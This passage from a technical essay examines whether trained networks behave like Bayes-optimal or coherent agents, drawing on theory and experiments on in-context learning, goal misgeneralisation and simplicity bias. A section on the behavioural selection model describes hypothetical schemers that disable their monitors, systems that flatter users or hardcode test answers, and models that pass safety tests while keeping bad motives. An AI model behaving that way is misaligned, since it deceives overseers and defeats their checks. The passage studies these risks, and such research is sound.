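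They also prove that the Bayes-optimal predictor can quickly identify the type of task it faces. The weight it gives to wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that every further example favours the right type by at least a fixed amount on average. Suppose half the training coins come from the uniform distribution and half from Beta(10, 10). Three heads in three tosses have probability 1/4 for the uniform type and 1/7 for the other, so after seeing them the ideal predictor gives the uniform type 7/11 of the weight and forecasts heads with probability 0.71. These two types don't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because their forecasts converge as the tosses accumulate and later tosses provide less and less evidence about the type. The remaining doubt also affects the forecast less and less.

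*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says that in-context learning "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture". Its example is ridge regression, a method that pulls estimates towards zero. If the unknown coefficients and the noise are both normally distributed, ridge regression gives the Bayes-optimal predictions when the strength of the pull is set by the ratio of their variances. In the problem of the ten means, a network trained on laboratories whose true means have variance 9 should therefore learn to multiply each observation by 0.9, and a network trained on means with variance 0.1 should learn to multiply by 0.09. Applied to means with variance 9, the second network would do almost as badly as guessing zero.

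Other recent work uses the same target. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) claims that one class of networks with a running memory, when trained on many tasks, approaches Bayes-optimal prediction in the limit. It also claims that on some families of tasks these networks can beat a transformer, which it models as a learner that simply fits the examples in its prompt. If so, the architectures differ in how closely they approach the target, but the training distribution still sets the target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) judges every in-context learner by its Bayes gap and calls the posterior predictive distribution the "normative target". That target is normative only for someone who wants good performance on the training mixture, since a different mixture would give a different target.

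### What average loss leaves open

Even an exact minimiser can do anything with data that never occur in training. Suppose every training coin has two heads or two tails. The ideal forecast for heads on the next toss is 1 after a head and 0 after a tail, but no training sequence contains both. If a network is then given an ordinary coin that lands heads and then tails, the average loss doesn't constrain its next forecast, which depends instead on its inductive bias. If some states never come up, an optimal policy can even be dominated, like the engineer's plan to switch off his telephone.

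Optimal policies can also differ on data that do occur. Mikulik and colleagues point out that some reward problems have several optimal policies, so they compared agents on such problems by the rewards they earned rather than by how often they chose each action. Under log loss, only one forecast of the training data is optimal.

But even perfect forecasts need not identify the prior over states. Suppose the training coins come in only three kinds, with biases of about 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, in the proportions 5 : 8 : 5. The averages of q, q² and so on up to q⁵ are the same as for uniform biases, so every sequence of up to five tosses has the same probability as under the uniform prior. The forecast after three heads in a row is still 0.8. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, however, the uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.79 and the three-coin prior gives 0.89. A network trained only on sequences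 of five tosses could match both priors perfectly in training, and its training loss would not depend on which of the two later forecasts it gave.

Log loss determines the mixture M, but different sets of states with different weights can produce the same mixture. For a language model trained on documents, M is the distribution of the documents. We can describe it as a mixture of authors, topics or tasks, and any two descriptions that match in the probability they give each document lead to the same ideal predictions.

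### Weights and stakes

When the accountant doubled the northern losses, the prior that fits the engineer's behaviour changed. The prior that fits a trained system's behaviour also depends on the losses we assign. The average loss is a sum over states of each state's weight times the loss in that state. If we multiply every loss in one state by a positive number c and divide that state's weight by c, the sum stays the same for every policy. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one again multiplies every policy's average by the same positive number, so the same policies remain optimal.

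Suppose 90 per cent of the faults in one training run are in the north and the losses are the usual ones. In another run, the faults are evenly split between north and south, but every loss in the northern state is nine times as large. The north counts nine times as much as the south in both runs, so the ideal policy in both is to ignore the panel and always drive north. No test of that policy can show which run produced it.

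Forecasts have the same ambiguity. Suppose a training program draws each coin's probability of heads, q, uniformly between 0 and 1, but multiplies the log loss on each sequence by q⁹(1 − q)⁹. Apart from a constant factor, the network then minimises the same average as if q had been drawn from Beta(10, 10) and the loss left unweighted, so after three heads it predicts another with probability 0.57. This is not an estimate of how often that happened in training, where 80 per cent of the sequences that start with three heads continue with another.

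Economists and philosophers call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that if a utility function and a prior that gives every state some weight together represent a person's choices, then any other such prior represents them equally well, provided the utilities in each state change to compensate. For example, a prior with equal weights on all states can always represent the same choices.

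He also discusses a 1990 example from Schervish and colleagues, in which the exchange rate between two currencies depends on whether some event happens. Counting the same prizes in the other currency changes a person's apparent probability for the event from 1/2 to 1/3, just as the accountant's doubling did for the engineer.

Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that each outcome is equally valuable in every state, but Baccelli stresses that choices alone can't justify this assumption. According to a common view, choices can separate beliefs from values only if the person can influence which state comes about. Baccelli thinks this is too pessimistic, but argues that expected-utility maximisers are more exposed to the problem than other agents. An ideal minimiser of average loss maximises expected utility, so the problem applies to it in full. Its trainers can solve the problem only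 because they know the training distribution and the loss separately.

### Capacity, samples and optimisation

The argument describes an ideal system, in which the network can represent the Bayes-optimal policy, the training data accurately reflect the training distribution, and the optimiser finds the minimum. Hülskamp and colleagues split a network's excess average loss into parts that correspond to these assumptions.

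*Approximation error* is how far the best network that the architecture allows falls short of the optimum. For example, if a network can output only one fixed probability, its best choice is 0.5 for both distributions of coins, and its excess average loss is 0.106 for uniform biases and 0.003 for Beta(10, 10). Mikulik and colleagues note that a network must at least be able to distinguish the memory states that the optimal policy needs. To make 20 forecasts for one coin, before the first toss and after each of the first 19 tosses, the optimal policy must distinguish 210 pairs of heads and tails counts. They add that nobody knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely.

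*Estimation error* comes from training on a limited sample. Among 100 coin-flip sequences with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, about 25 start with three heads. The share of these that continue with a fourth typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.08, and a network that fits the sample exactly will reproduce the difference. With a million sequences, the typical difference is below 0.001. Hülskamp and colleagues expect this error to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training datasets, and a program that generates artificial data can supply as many as the available computing power allows.

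In Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, a larger network reduces the approximation error but needs more data to limit the estimation error. They suggest that language models train on so much text that essentially only the posterior variance remains. But their bound assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the sample, so it omits *optimisation error*, the extra loss from stopping at other parameters. Ortega and colleagues regard exact minimisation as a very strong assumption, and Hülskamp and colleagues say that neither larger networks nor longer training guarantees a smaller optimisation error.

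Training on rewards can also leave the optimiser with too little data. If a network almost never pulls the unknown lever early in training, it gets too few successes to learn that a second pull would be worthwhile, and it may settle on the known lever even when the training distribution favours exploring.

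## The argument that training enforces performance and not coherence

A network that settles on the known lever has a low average loss, but not the lowest. On another view of trained systems, such shortfalls are normal, because training lowers the average loss and removes incoherence only where it hurts performance on the training tasks. Coherence is then at most a by-product of good performance, and a system can be coherent in some situations and not in others.

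### The trader's unchecked code

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt criticizes the Dutch book argument by imagining a trader who is about to run a program that will make thousands of dollars. A colleague tells her to wait and add checks that no subset of the trades will lose money. Steinhardt thinks this is bad advice, because the checks would slow the program down and she could spend the time writing another profitable program. Yudkowsky replied that a principle of reasoning that inherently allows Dutch books must give some wrong answers. The trader can accept this claim about principles and still run her program without the checks.

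Suppose a trading program earns 10,000 dollars a day. Each day it buys 1,000 shares on one exchange and at the same moment sells them on another for 2 cents less per share, for a certain loss of 20 dollars. If checking for such trades would slow the program enough to cost it 500 dollars a day in missed trades, the program with the checks would earn less than the original and so wouldn't dominate it. A program that left out the losing trades without running the checks would dominate the original, but someone would have to find that program.

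The best reply to Steinhardt is that training can find incoherence without anyone looking for it. Suppose an automatic process makes small changes to the program, runs each version on past trading days, and keeps the changes that raise the average profit. The losing trades happen every day, so dropping them adds 20 dollars to the average daily profit. The process will probably drop them eventually, although it never checks for Dutch books. Training tends to remove incoherence that lowers a neural network's performance on common tasks in the same way.

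The reply works only for losses that occur often enough. If the program makes the losing trades only when a price feed fails, which happens on one day in 2,500, dropping them raises the average profit by less than a cent a day. Ordinary variation in profits would hide a difference that small.

### How much waste a low average loss allows

We can calculate how much waste can remain. Suppose a trained system follows rule d, which has an excess average loss of e, and another rule d′ dominates it. No rule has an average loss below the lowest achievable, so d′ can beat d on average by at most e:

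Σₛ D(s) · [R(s, d) − R(s, d′)] ≤ e

Because d′ dominates d, none of the differences in brackets is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. For a state s with training weight m, this gives

R(s, d) − R(s, d′) ≤ e/m

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and e is 0.001. In a state with a training weight of 0.01, the dominating rule can improve on the system by at most 0.1. In a state with a weight of 0.0001, the bound is 10, which excludes nothing, because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The same is true of any state whose weight is e or less.

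The derivation requires d′ to dominate d. A rule that does worse than d in some states can improve on it by more than e/m in another. For example, when faults are equally likely at the two plants, the engineer who follows the panel has an excess average loss of zero, but always driving north has a risk 1.8 lower than his when the fault is in the north.

The same reasoning applies to groups of states. If e is 0.001, the states in which d′ improves on d by 0.1 or more can together have at most 1 per cent of the training weight. The group bound is more useful for a language model, since few long prompts occur twice in training and each one has almost no weight. It limits how common serious waste can be, but not where it occurs.

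*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result. The reward measures a true goal, but a *proxy goal* calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing the proxy. Let α be the training weight of the situations in which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, and let total reward lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average reward, it may therefore produce such a policy when α is no larger than ε.

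The loss after training can be much larger. Suppose that 99 per cent of the situations in deployment separate the two goals, and that pursuing the proxy forfeits more than half the possible reward in each. The policy then loses more than 0.495 on average. The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but not that training is likely to produce one. That likelihood depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

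### Training on two sequences

Dominance excludes none of the 128 predictors of three bits. Suppose we train a predictor on 000 half the time and on 111 the other half. Its first guess is always wrong for one of the two sequences, so the lowest possible average is half an error. To reach it, the predictor must guess 0 after 0 and 00, and 1 after 1 and 11. This fixes four of its seven guesses. The first guess and the guesses after 01 and 10 don't affect the average, so 2³ = 8 predictors are optimal.

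Training on just two sequences therefore excludes 120 predictors that dominance allows. But it puts no constraint on what a predictor does after 01 or 10, because neither pair ever comes up. The optimal predictors use one of four rules for the third bit:

| Rule for the third bit | Guess after 01 | Guess after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| Guess 0 unless both bits were 1 | 0 | 0 |
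| Guess 1 unless both bits were 0 | 1 | 1 |

Good performance on 000 and 111 also means worse performance on the other six sequences. Every predictor makes 12 errors over all eight sequences. An optimal one makes only one error on the two training sequences, so it makes the other 11 on the remaining six. It gets 61 per cent of its guesses wrong there, compared with an average of 50 per cent for a coin toss.

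Now suppose that one training sequence in a thousand is 010, and that 000 and 111 share the rest equally. The best predictor guesses 0 for the first bit and 0 after 01. A predictor that guesses 0 first and then copies the previous bit makes one more error on 010 and does equally well on 000 and 111. If these three sequences are the only states, the best predictor dominates the copying one. The copying predictor has an excess average loss of 0.001 errors, and 010 has a weight of 0.001, so the bound on the difference in that state is one error. The actual difference is also one error, so no tighter bound holds in general.

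### Why dominated rules survive training

An optimiser that always found the minimum would correct the guess after 01. Real training may not, partly because it changes a policy in whatever way lowers the average loss, even if the change makes some states worse. Suppose 99 per cent of the engineer's faults are in the north. Following the panel has an average loss of 1.8, and no rule dominates it. Driving north when the panel points north and waiting otherwise has an average loss of 1.67, but another rule dominates it. Switching from the first rule to the second raises the expected loss when the fault is in the south from 1.8 to 8.2 but lowers the average, so training can move a system from an undominated rule to a dominated one. If training continued to the minimum, it would reach the rule of always driving north, with an average loss of 0.09, but it may stop before that.

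The architecture may also be unable to express the dominating rule. Suppose a network that predicts three bits can store only the last one. It has to make the same guess after 01 as after 11, and since 111 is far more common than 010, its best guess is 1. A network that can store two bits could treat the two cases differently and would dominate it. Training cannot turn the first network into the second. The smaller network is undominated among the rules that its own architecture can express.

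Even if the network can express the better rule, the optimiser may take a very long time to find it. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability p that a predictor gives to 0 after 01, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that training uses log loss. Each step of plain gradient descent raises θ by an average of ηm(1 − p), where η is the step size and m is the weight of 010. Starting from p = 0.5, training takes about 10.2/(ηm) steps to reach p = 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, this is about 200 steps if 010 makes up half the training data, and about 100,000 if it makes up one thousandth.

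In a real network, the same parameters affect many guesses, so updates from common sequences can undo what the network learns from rare ones. But if the network learns something on common tasks that also applies to rare ones, it may perform far better on the rare ones than the bound guarantees. The bound covers the worst case, and only experiments can show how close real networks come to it.

### Cheese in the corner

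Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much training weight a rare situation needs. In one of their simulated tasks, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, but in a share α of the training mazes it is somewhere else. The network controlling the mouse sees the whole maze, including the cheese, so an ideal policy takes the best route in every maze. This policy dominates one that always heads for the corner. It would not dominate that policy if the list of states also included mazes that looked the same but gave the reward in the corner.

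They trained networks with values of α from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested them on mazes in which the cheese had moved. With a fixed mix of training mazes, the networks kept heading for the corner until α was about 10 per cent. The threshold was about the same in a second task, in which the mouse earns rewards by opening chests and needs a key for each one. Networks trained on levels with few keys and many chests gave too much priority to collecting keys when keys were plentiful. In a third task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1 per cent of training mazes was enough to make the networks go to the cheese. Much longer training on this task lowered the threshold slightly.

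These networks did not reach the minimum, since going to the cheese would have earned more reward on average whenever α was above zero. But when α is 1 per cent, a network that ignores the cheese loses at most a hundredth of the total possible reward. Steinhardt's trader leaves this kind of loss in her program, and in two of the three tasks it also remained after training.

A different training method can remove much of this waste. A policy's regret in a maze is the gap between its reward and the best achievable reward there. If an adversary keeps choosing the mazes with the highest regret, a policy that ignores the cheese will face more and more mazes in which the cheese has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward for every mixture of the listed mazes.

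The practical versions store mazes in which the network appears to have high regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of these versions trained the mouse to reach the cheese when α was 1 per cent. The most powerful version also edited stored mazes and calculated the best achievable reward exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every positive α tested. When it instead estimated the best reward from the network's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task.

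So training can enforce something close to a state-by-state standard if its designers build that standard in, but only in the states that the adversary can find or create. When every training maze had the cheese in the corner, the method worked only if the edits could move the cheese.

### A coin at the end of every level

The mouse experiments built on earlier work in which the revealing situations had zero weight in training. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the right end of the level. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random accessible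 place. The network still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

In the training levels, running to the end earns the same reward as going for the coin, so the two policies have the same average performance. Inductive bias determines which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever goal is easier, for instance because its features are simpler or its rewards are more frequent.

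In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their network collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a policy that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent. They think the network's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

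Their paper promotes the company's proprietary method, which uses images from the new levels to form two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person picks one, and the network trains on it for another 100,000 steps. The network then collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. The original training had not distinguished between the two goals, and one bit of information from a person was enough to do so.

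Langosco and colleagues also found an inconsistency in their network. One part, the *actor*, chooses the moves, and another, the *critic*, estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the player pass through that wall, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The same training had given the actor and the critic different goals. This difference did not reduce the reward in the training levels, which ended when the player reached the coin beside the wall. Anyone who expects training to make a whole system coherent has to explain why it would remove an inconsistency like this.

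Another tie arose in a maze where the training reward was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the network could go to a yellow gem or a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. If a network that ignores the coin collects about 55 per cent of the moved coins by accident, ignoring them lowers its average reward in this training by only about 0.9 per cent. A small loss of reward was therefore enough to reduce misgeneralisation here, though it was not enough for the mouse looking for cheese in the corner.

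*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later collected coins throughout the level. It had never seen a coin in the left or middle of a level during training, so here inductive bias extended the intended goal to states with no training weight. By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner of the maze, their networks still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

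### A bias towards simple rules

Much of the research on inductive bias concerns simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They trained networks on the correct answers for 64 strings and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, ways to fill in the missing answers, and all of them fit the training data. A learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

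To find out why, they set the parameters of untrained networks at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity K by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one. This balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If it fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions with complexity 20.

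Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. Networks with the weaker bias also reached zero error on the training strings, but they did significantly worse on the test strings when the target was simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets. Training gave results close to those from drawing random networks and keeping only the ones that fit the data. In this small setting, then, most of the preference for simple functions came from the architecture and the initial parameters rather than from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues think the optimiser may contribute more to the success of large language models.

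They call the probabilities of the functions in untrained networks a prior. This prior is over functions and exists before any training data, so it differs from both the prior over states in the complete class theorem and the training distribution. Two networks with the same training distribution can have different priors over functions and behave differently wherever several functions fit the training data equally well.

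Simplicity bias could also be a reason to expect coherence. A system that follows one set of probabilities and one goal may be simpler to describe than a system with unrelated habits for each situation. If so, inductive bias would produce coherent behaviour even in states training never reaches. This is a better argument for coherence than the one from dominance, but we can't use it to predict which coherent behaviour will result. Running to the end of the level and fetching the coin are both coherent goals. All four rules for the third bit are also simple, and which is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity.

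The amount of training data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The description length under a given rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number of training examples N times the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions add. Suppose a photograph's background is a crude guide to whether it shows a water bird or a land bird, the bird's shape is a better guide, and the best predictions also use small clues about where the photograph comes from. The lengths might be as follows.

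| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits wasted per example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the background | 100 | 0.1 |
| Use the bird's shape | 1,100 | 0.01 |
| Use everything, including clues to the source | 11,100 | 0 |

With these numbers, the shortest description uses the background up to about 11,000 examples, the bird's shape from there to one million, and all the available clues beyond that. This last rule is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, but it may fail on photographs from a new source because the clues may no longer indicate the same thing. More data can therefore make a network more reliable outside its training distribution at first and less reliable later. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks, and they report that networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

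The theory also suggests when a network would correct a mistake in a rare state. If the correction takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves one bit each time a state with a weight of 0.0001 occurs, the savings exceed the added length only after about 10 million training examples. With less data, the shortest description includes the mistake, even though a rule without it would do better in that state and equally well in all others.

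None of this guarantees that simple rules will be good ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. It also cites an argument that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

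### Different motives with the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* in December 2025 to predict which motives training will produce in AI systems. They use "cognitive pattern" for whatever inside a system drives its choices. The model asks which patterns lead to behaviour in training that causes training to keep them, so that they still influence the system in deployment. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, one of its authors describes three kinds of pattern that would do well:

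- A *fitness-seeker* aims at having influence in deployment for its own sake, or at something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and aims at influence in deployment because it would help to achieve that goal.
- A *kludge* pursues a collection of things that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.

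If one way of behaving scores best in training, an ideal version of each pattern behaves that way, so the training score can't distinguish between them. They may behave very differently in deployment. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, whereas the post's author thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. A schemer has a single overall goal, while a kludge may have no goal that covers situations outside training, so a high score is no evidence that a system has one goal rather than a patchwork of them.

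The model is an informal argument with no experiment to support it. Its author thinks it is quite predictive in the short to medium term but lists important things it leaves out. The most important is how a system's own reflection affects its motives, since the author says reflection might turn out to be their main cause. Motives may also change in deployment as AI systems exchange information and remember more, much as culture has changed human motives. Someone who expects coherence could appeal to reflection, since a system that reflects on its goals might notice and resolve conflicts between them. This would be a separate argument from the one about training away waste, because the coherence would come from the system's reasoning.

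*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a research agenda, calls for testing models in unusual situations, where competing explanations of their motives predict different behaviour. Most existing methods describe how a model behaves in situations like those it trained on, and such descriptions often can't distinguish between these explanations. If training improves a model's scores on safety tests without changing its motives, the model may pass the tests and still behave badly in rare situations.

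## Do trained networks behave like the Bayes-optimal rule for their training tasks?

On simple tasks, researchers can calculate the Bayes-optimal rule exactly and compare it with what a trained network does. The argument from average performance implies that the network's outputs should match the posterior predictive distribution for its training tasks. The argument from training away waste implies only that some prior fits the outputs, so few results could count against it. If training enforces performance and not coherence, a network should be close to the optimum where mistakes add a lot to the training loss, and inductive bias should determine what it does elsewhere.

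### Twenty tosses of a coin

Later comparisons build on one from 2020, in which Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory state from each step to the next. In the bandit tasks, the network repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payouts. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn task parameters.

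In three of the prediction tasks, the network forecast the tosses of a coin. The coin's bias was drawn from a uniform distribution in the first task, from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours heavily biased coins, in the second, and from Beta(1, 5), which makes heads rare, in the third. After three heads in a row, the ideal probabilities of another head are 0.80, 0.875 and 0.44 respectively, so networks that have learned the right priors must make quite different forecasts from the same three tosses.

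Mikulik and colleagues measured the gap by calculating the divergence between the optimal forecast and the network's forecast at each step, adding these up over the 20 steps, and averaging the totals over 500 episodes. A forecast of 0.78 where 0.80 is optimal would add about 0.001. They trained ten networks on each task and describe the networks' behaviour as "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum, both in forecasts and in the rewards earned from the levers. In the paper's example episodes, which run for 30 steps, the match lasts beyond the 20 steps used in training. The ten networks differed from one another early in training, but they all converged to nearly the same behaviour.

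The experiment also tested the claim by Ortega and colleagues that the network's memory keeps track of sufficient statistics. A second network learned to translate the first network's memory state into the state of the Bayes-optimal program, which for a coin is the number of heads and tails. The program's forecasts from the translated states closely matched the first network's forecasts. When the program's states were translated into memory states instead, the forecasts sometimes differed.

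Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states, and training doesn't directly reward merging such states. But a close match between states is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often matched about as closely, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history and so retains the whole history. Training has to teach the network what to output from those states.

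These conditions were close to those the derivation assumes, with a constant supply of new tasks, a large enough network and long training. Networks that received only the last few observations performed much worse.

### What a prior is worth in bits

If the training distribution supplies the prior, the losses of two networks trained on different distributions should differ by a predictable amount on the same data. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested this with transformers. One network trained on coins whose bias was 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and another trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. Both then made 256 forecasts for each of a set of new coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. The first network's total base-2 log loss over the 256 forecasts was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the Bayes-optimal predictors for the two training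 distributions is 2.290 bits. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

Feder and Urbanke also tested trained networks on data that broke the rules of the training tasks. In one kind of training, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers changed independently of each other. For the test, they shuffled the 64 labels. The ideal predictor for the training tasks still fits two independent processes, which can't describe the shuffled data however much of it there is. They calculated that for one type of source, it would eventually lose 2.237 bits more per symbol than a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. On a geometric average, both gave the actual next symbol about a fifth of its true probability.

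Like the forecaster who always announces 0.3, both predictors have a prior that no evidence can correct. Training would almost never produce such a sequence, so the average training loss hardly constrains what a network does with one. The transformer nevertheless did what the Bayesian calculation implies, which counts against expecting a collection of unrelated habits wherever training exerts no pressure. The match was worse earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols from the same type of source, the gap from the ideal predictor was 0.209 bits for a two-layer transformer and 0.062 bits for a four-layer one.

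The size of the network mattered more when the researchers hid the structure. In another task, 16 symbols stood for pairs of numbers, but the table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor loses 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knows the source. By the same measure, a simpler Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and learns the 16 symbols separately loses 0.124. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than this simpler predictor, losing 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs. Eight-layer transformers with four times as much training lost only 0.040. Someone who tested only the two-layer networks might have concluded that those networks had the wrong prior.

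*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests networks on *Bayesian wind tunnels*, tasks where the exact posterior is known and memorising the training sequences is provably impossible. Small transformers matched the posterior to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. Plain feed-forward networks of similar capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger on the same target. The paper attributes the difference to whether an architecture can perform three operations that a task may need: adding up evidence, carrying beliefs forward as a hidden state changes, and retrieving stored hypotheses by their content. An architecture that can't perform the operations a task needs won't reach the optimum, whatever the training distribution.

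Some researchers have compared whole posteriors as well as forecasts. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers turned a dataset directly into a distribution over hidden parameters. According to the summary, these distributions often matched or came close to those from slow, high-quality sampling methods, and often stayed close when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

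### When training reuses its tasks

The coin experiments have an unlimited supply of new coins, but real training data contain a limited number of tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examined what a network learns from a fixed set of tasks. Each task was a list w of eight coefficients. The researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution before training and trained the network only on those. The network received up to 16 examples, each with an input x of eight numbers and an output y equal to w · x plus noise of variance 0.25. It had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it.

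Two rules are natural candidates for what the network might learn. The one that minimises the average training loss gives equal prior weight to the M tasks. If Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that task i makes on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance, this rule estimates the coefficients as

Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

This is an average of the training tasks that gives more weight to those that fit the examples. The other candidate is ridge regression. With the inputs so far as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as a vector y, its estimate is

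(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

This estimate is optimal if any list of coefficients can occur, with probabilities given by the normal distribution from which the M tasks came.

A version with one coefficient shows how the rules differ. Suppose the only training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, and a new task has a slope of 0.5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the first rule estimates a slope of 0.96 and ridge regression estimates 0.4. After four such examples, the first rule's estimate has settled at 1.00, the nearest training slope, and ridge regression's estimate is 0.47 and approaching the true slope.

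With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer's loss closely followed that of the first rule. It did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks eventually moved the network away from ridge regression and towards the first rule, while above the threshold it moved the network closer to ridge regression. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

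The network above the threshold did not minimise its training loss, since the first rule would have scored better on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call it "non-Bayesian" in the sense that its prior wasn't the training distribution. But its predictions did match a different prior, the normal distribution from which the M training tasks were sampled. The training distribution puts all its probability on those M tasks, 1/M on each, while the normal distribution puts all its probability on tasks that the network never trained on.

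The exact form of the argument from average performance fails here, but the extra training loss from using ridge regression becomes small as M grows, because the first rule approaches ridge regression. The third view predicts that networks leave small losses in place, but it doesn't by itself predict that the network will settle on such a useful rule.

Simplicity bias is one possible explanation. A network that used the first rule with 16,384 tasks would have to store 131,072 coefficients, and ridge regression needs none of them. But limited memory alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because widening the eight-layer transformer, over a reasonable range, did not change its threshold. A blurred version of the first rule treats each known task as a small cloud of similar tasks, as if the network remembered them imprecisely. Even with the best amount of blur, this version did worse on new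 tasks than the network did.

Networks trained on enough tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, learned the optimal rule for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

### Memorising, generalising and training time

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for a formula that predicts which rule a transformer will use. They call the optimal rule for the finite training set the *memorising predictor* and the optimal rule for the distribution it was drawn from the *generalising predictor*. Besides regression, they studied a classification task and an urn task, where the network predicts the type of the next ball. There, the generalising predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count, much like the rule for coins with uniform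 biases.

Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them from the start, while those trained on many generalised throughout training. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised first and memorised later, so the same network could fit two different priors at different times.

In the formula, the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

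η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

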